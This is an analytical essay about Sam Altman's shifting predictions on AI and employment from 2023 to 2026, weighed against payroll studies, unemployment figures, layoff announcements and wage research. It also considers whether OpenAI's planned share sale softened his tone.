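Altman was gloomier in March 2026, at a summit held by the investment firm BlackRock. He said capitalism had depended on a rough balance of power between labor and capital, which would change if it became "hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. He added, "I don't think anyone knows what to do," and predicted a "painful adjustment" over the next few years, according to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This differs from predicting mass unemployment, because workers might lose their bargaining power even if they all kept their jobs. They can ask for more money because their employer loses something if they leave, and the employer would lose less if a machine could do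 the work nearly as well.

Ten weeks later, Altman sounded relieved. On 26 May he told a bank's conference in Sydney by video that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026). He no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse", though he said one might still happen. He gave evidence from his own experience, saying he had let an AI answer his messages, found that people cared about hearing from him, and gone back to writing some of them himself.

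In August he gave the podcaster David Senra another explanation. He said he had expected much more disruption "very quickly" after GPT-4, with the software business up for grabs, but "the economy just has so much inertia", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*.

That fits poorly with the machine-generated summary of the Noah interview, in which Altman already expects inertia to slow change. If the summary is accurate, the simplest explanation is that he changed his mind during 2023. GPT-4 came out in March, the month he told Fridman that customer service could soon have far fewer jobs. By December, nine months had passed without much upheaval, and at Davos in January he played down AGI's effect on jobs. But in Sydney he said he had expected more damage by 2026, so he can't have entirely stopped expecting fast change.

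In his most recent statement, Altman told Stanford business students in October that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, but more slowly than many expect (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*).

### The economy as a whole

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and the government cut 78,000 jobs from its earlier figures for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Payrolls had grown by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year (J News Network, *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports*, 2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, a low rate, which Rainey attributes to people leaving the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year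 (*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). One economist Rainey quotes called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

These totals rule out a jobs apocalypse, but they provide very little evidence about AI's effect on work. The unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, so it doesn't count a clerk who loses her job to a chatbot and gives up looking. Retirements or lower immigration could also explain a drop of a million people in the labor force.

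A better test compares workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research did this in *What is really happening to jobs?*, sorting occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen clearly more in the most exposed group. The method works less well for new entrants, because people who have never had a job have no occupation to sort them by.

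### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of harm concerns those people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to their peers, after accounting for other changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

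The August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. After November 2022, young people's employment fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three-fifths. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the exposed jobs then had 89 and the others had 110. The headline figure of 19% is how far 89 falls below 110, and about half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The 19% can't be compared directly with the earlier 16%, because the method changed. On the new measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

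Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and there is little sign that they are dismissing more of them. The gap is widest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly use it as an aid.

Critics have suggested other causes. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations started to fall between those dates. Remote work may also have made novices less attractive to employers, since they learn more slowly when they don't sit beside their colleagues. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or control for remote work. SIEPR notes that with extra controls, the decline doesn't become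 notable until 2024, by which time AI models were good enough to be a plausible cause.

The three economists acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the revision, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence predates generative AI, and that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. The estimates that produced the 16%, which allow for conditions at each firm, have become more sensitive to how the economists set them up. They call the patterns descriptive and decline to say how much of them AI caused.

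In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) did not find the same damage in the government's household survey. In June, July and August 2026, recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both results can be right. A graduate who fails to get a junior analyst's post and goes to work in a hotel counts towards the gap in the payroll study but is not unemployed. The household survey also reaches few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest effect.

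AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, though nobody can yet say with confidence by how much. Two of Altman's remarks fit this evidence poorly. In August 2025 he worried about the 62-year-old and thought the 22-year-old would be fine, but in the payroll data young workers have fallen behind and experienced workers have not. In Sydney he was relieved that firms had not eliminated entry-level white-collar jobs on the scale he had feared. He was right about that, but firms may have been filling fewer of those jobs, and the evidence of harm is strongest there.

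### Companies that buy AI and companies that blame it

The financial technology company Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs compared AI spending with headcount at nearly 22,000 American firms. Headcount grew 10.2% at the heaviest users, which spent over $30 per employee a month, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a Chinese article on AI executives' change of tone. This fits Altman's old argument that cheaper output can raise demand enough to keep people employed. But it is weak evidence that AI caused the growth, because a growing company has both more money for software and more reason to hire. Technology firms are also overrepresented among Ramp's customers. And if an adopter grows by taking business from a rival that then lays people off, a study of adopters will miss those layoffs.

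Goldman Sachs estimated, according to the same article, that AI had caused a net loss of about 16,000 US jobs a month over the previous year, mostly among young and entry-level workers. That comes to about 192,000 a year, or roughly one American worker in 900. A loss that small would be easy to miss in payrolls growing by 67,000 a month. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how many jobs there would have been without AI.

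Employers' own explanations point to a similar scale. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that companies announce and the reasons they give. AI was the top reason for three consecutive months through May 2026, Revell (2026) reported in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*. After a quiet autumn, employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times October's figure, and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year, 160% more than a year earlier, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The firm's Andy Challenger said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI too, not only technology companies.

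Over the same eleven months, though, *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that announced cuts for all reasons fell 41%, to 692,510. Announced cuts can also take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% runs to 2030. Companies also have a motive to blame AI, because it sounds better than admitting that they hired too many people. Altman complained in March that almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI "whether or not it really is about AI". He has an interest in saying so, but SIEPR reports the same suspicion among labor economists. The count can also understate AI's effect, because companies don't announce the jobs they decide not to advertise.

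In a YouGov survey of 1,250 Americans last summer, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. Three per cent of the American workforce is about five million people, more than twenty times the 214,218 job cuts that employers have attributed to AI over the same years. Part of the gap may be due to the many smaller layoffs that never make the news. But the survey figure is uncertain, because people who are let go often don't know the real reason, and 3% of this sample is fewer than 40 people.

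Altman's explanation, inertia, has good support. In the Census Bureau's survey, the most cautious of the surveys that SIEPR reviews, about 20% of American firms report using AI. Only 5% report any effect on employment, and as many of those report gains as losses. In Denmark, researchers who linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records found that tasks had changed but that jobs, hours and earnings had not.

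The hardest part of his March warning to judge is pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. In the occupations where people use AI most, they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable change in employment, with the worst effects among low earners. If that is right, workers are already losing bargaining power. But Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found nearly the opposite, that employment adjusted while base pay hardly did. Their result is somewhat more persuasive on this point because they had individual payroll records and could separate young workers from experienced ones.

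### Customer service as an example

Customer service is the fairest test of Altman's judgement, because in March 2023 he named it as an occupation that could have "way fewer jobs relatively soon". Three years later he described Indian entrepreneurs who hoped to run companies with no staff and leave customer support to AI.

There was good reason to expect job losses. SIEPR reports that an AI assistant raised agents' productivity by 15% in one large call centre. Novices resolved 30% more issues an hour, while the most skilled agents gained nothing and gave slightly worse answers. With a 15% gain, a company that needed 1,000 agents to handle a fixed number of calls would need only 870. If it cut the other 130 jobs by not replacing people who quit, the people it would otherwise have hired would be mostly young.

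The payroll records look much like that. Since November 2022, the number of early-career customer service representatives has fallen notably, while the number of older ones has stayed fairly stable or grown. The fall for young workers across all the highly exposed occupations was 11%. Employers now hire fewer novices, the group that the assistant helped most. The two findings are compatible, because a tool that lets a beginner work like a veteran also lets a company manage with fewer beginners.

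About half of the companies that had cut customer service jobs because of AI were planning to hire people again after problems with quality, according to Wallstreetcn. Altman was right about the direction of change for newcomers, but three and a half years on, "way fewer jobs" has not come true for the occupation as a whole, and "relatively soon" is getting hard to defend.

Altman's forecast for programming, which was optimistic from the start, has been a little more accurate. SIEPR finds that employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly, and that job postings for software developers have lately grown faster than those for other jobs. But job prospects have worsened for young developers, as they have for young customer service agents, and Altman did not predict this when he argued that there was unmet demand for software.

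### Did the share sale change his tone?

When Altman spoke in Sydney, OpenAI was weeks away from confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, possibly at a valuation of $1 trillion, according to Reuters. Wallstreetcn quotes Bob Hutchins, an AI strategy adviser, who argues that no company can court bankers and small investors with talk of social collapse. It also cites David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who says technology leaders have realized that telling people their product will wreck the economy is terrible marketing, especially when they want permission to build data centers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, softened his warnings at about the same time, and his company was also preparing a share sale.

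The reply is that unemployment was still low in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Anyone who had expected mass layoffs by then should have revised the forecast, whatever their commercial interests.

Neither account fits perfectly. The labor data improved little between the BlackRock summit in March and the Sydney conference in May. Employers named AI as their main reason for layoffs throughout that spring, and the gap for young workers widened. Altman cited no employment figures in Sydney. On the other hand, he gave his bleakest account of labor and capital to an audience of investors, which would be odd if he were tailoring his views to them. Investors may not mind hearing that software can replace wages, since that is much of the reason to pay a trillion dollars for OpenAI. The pressure to sound gentler is more likely to come from voters and politicians, as Autor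 suggests. By August Altman was complaining that people in AI frightened the public with talk of half of all jobs disappearing. He still told the Stanford students in October that AI would take over large parts of current work, so his forecast has changed less than his tone.

### Sharing the gains

Altman admitted in March that he had no answer to the shift from labor to capital. He instead offered his usual hope of abundance, saying OpenAI wanted to "flood the world with intelligence" and make it too cheap to meter. By autumn he was advising people to start companies. He told the Stanford students that it was a great time to do "the new thing", and on Senra's podcast he had presented AI as a source of personal freedom that would help people start smaller businesses, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. This may be excellent advice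 for a Stanford MBA, but it is not much use to the 62-year-old he worried about in 2025.

Fortune reported in March that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation had pledged $1 billion to soften the effect of AI on jobs. Divided among the 142,393 people whose jobs employers said they were cutting because of AI in 2026, that would be about $7,000 each, which would help pay for retraining. The pledge equals about one week of the $50 billion that OpenAI meant to spend on computing that year, according to Windows Central. OpenAI has also joined with building trades unions to train more construction workers, whom it needs for its data centers.

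Unemployment insurance, the main public protection in the United States, predates these developments. It pays people who have lost a job if they had earned enough beforehand. A graduate who hasn't been hired generally gets nothing from it, and she doesn't get severance pay or advance notice of a layoff either.
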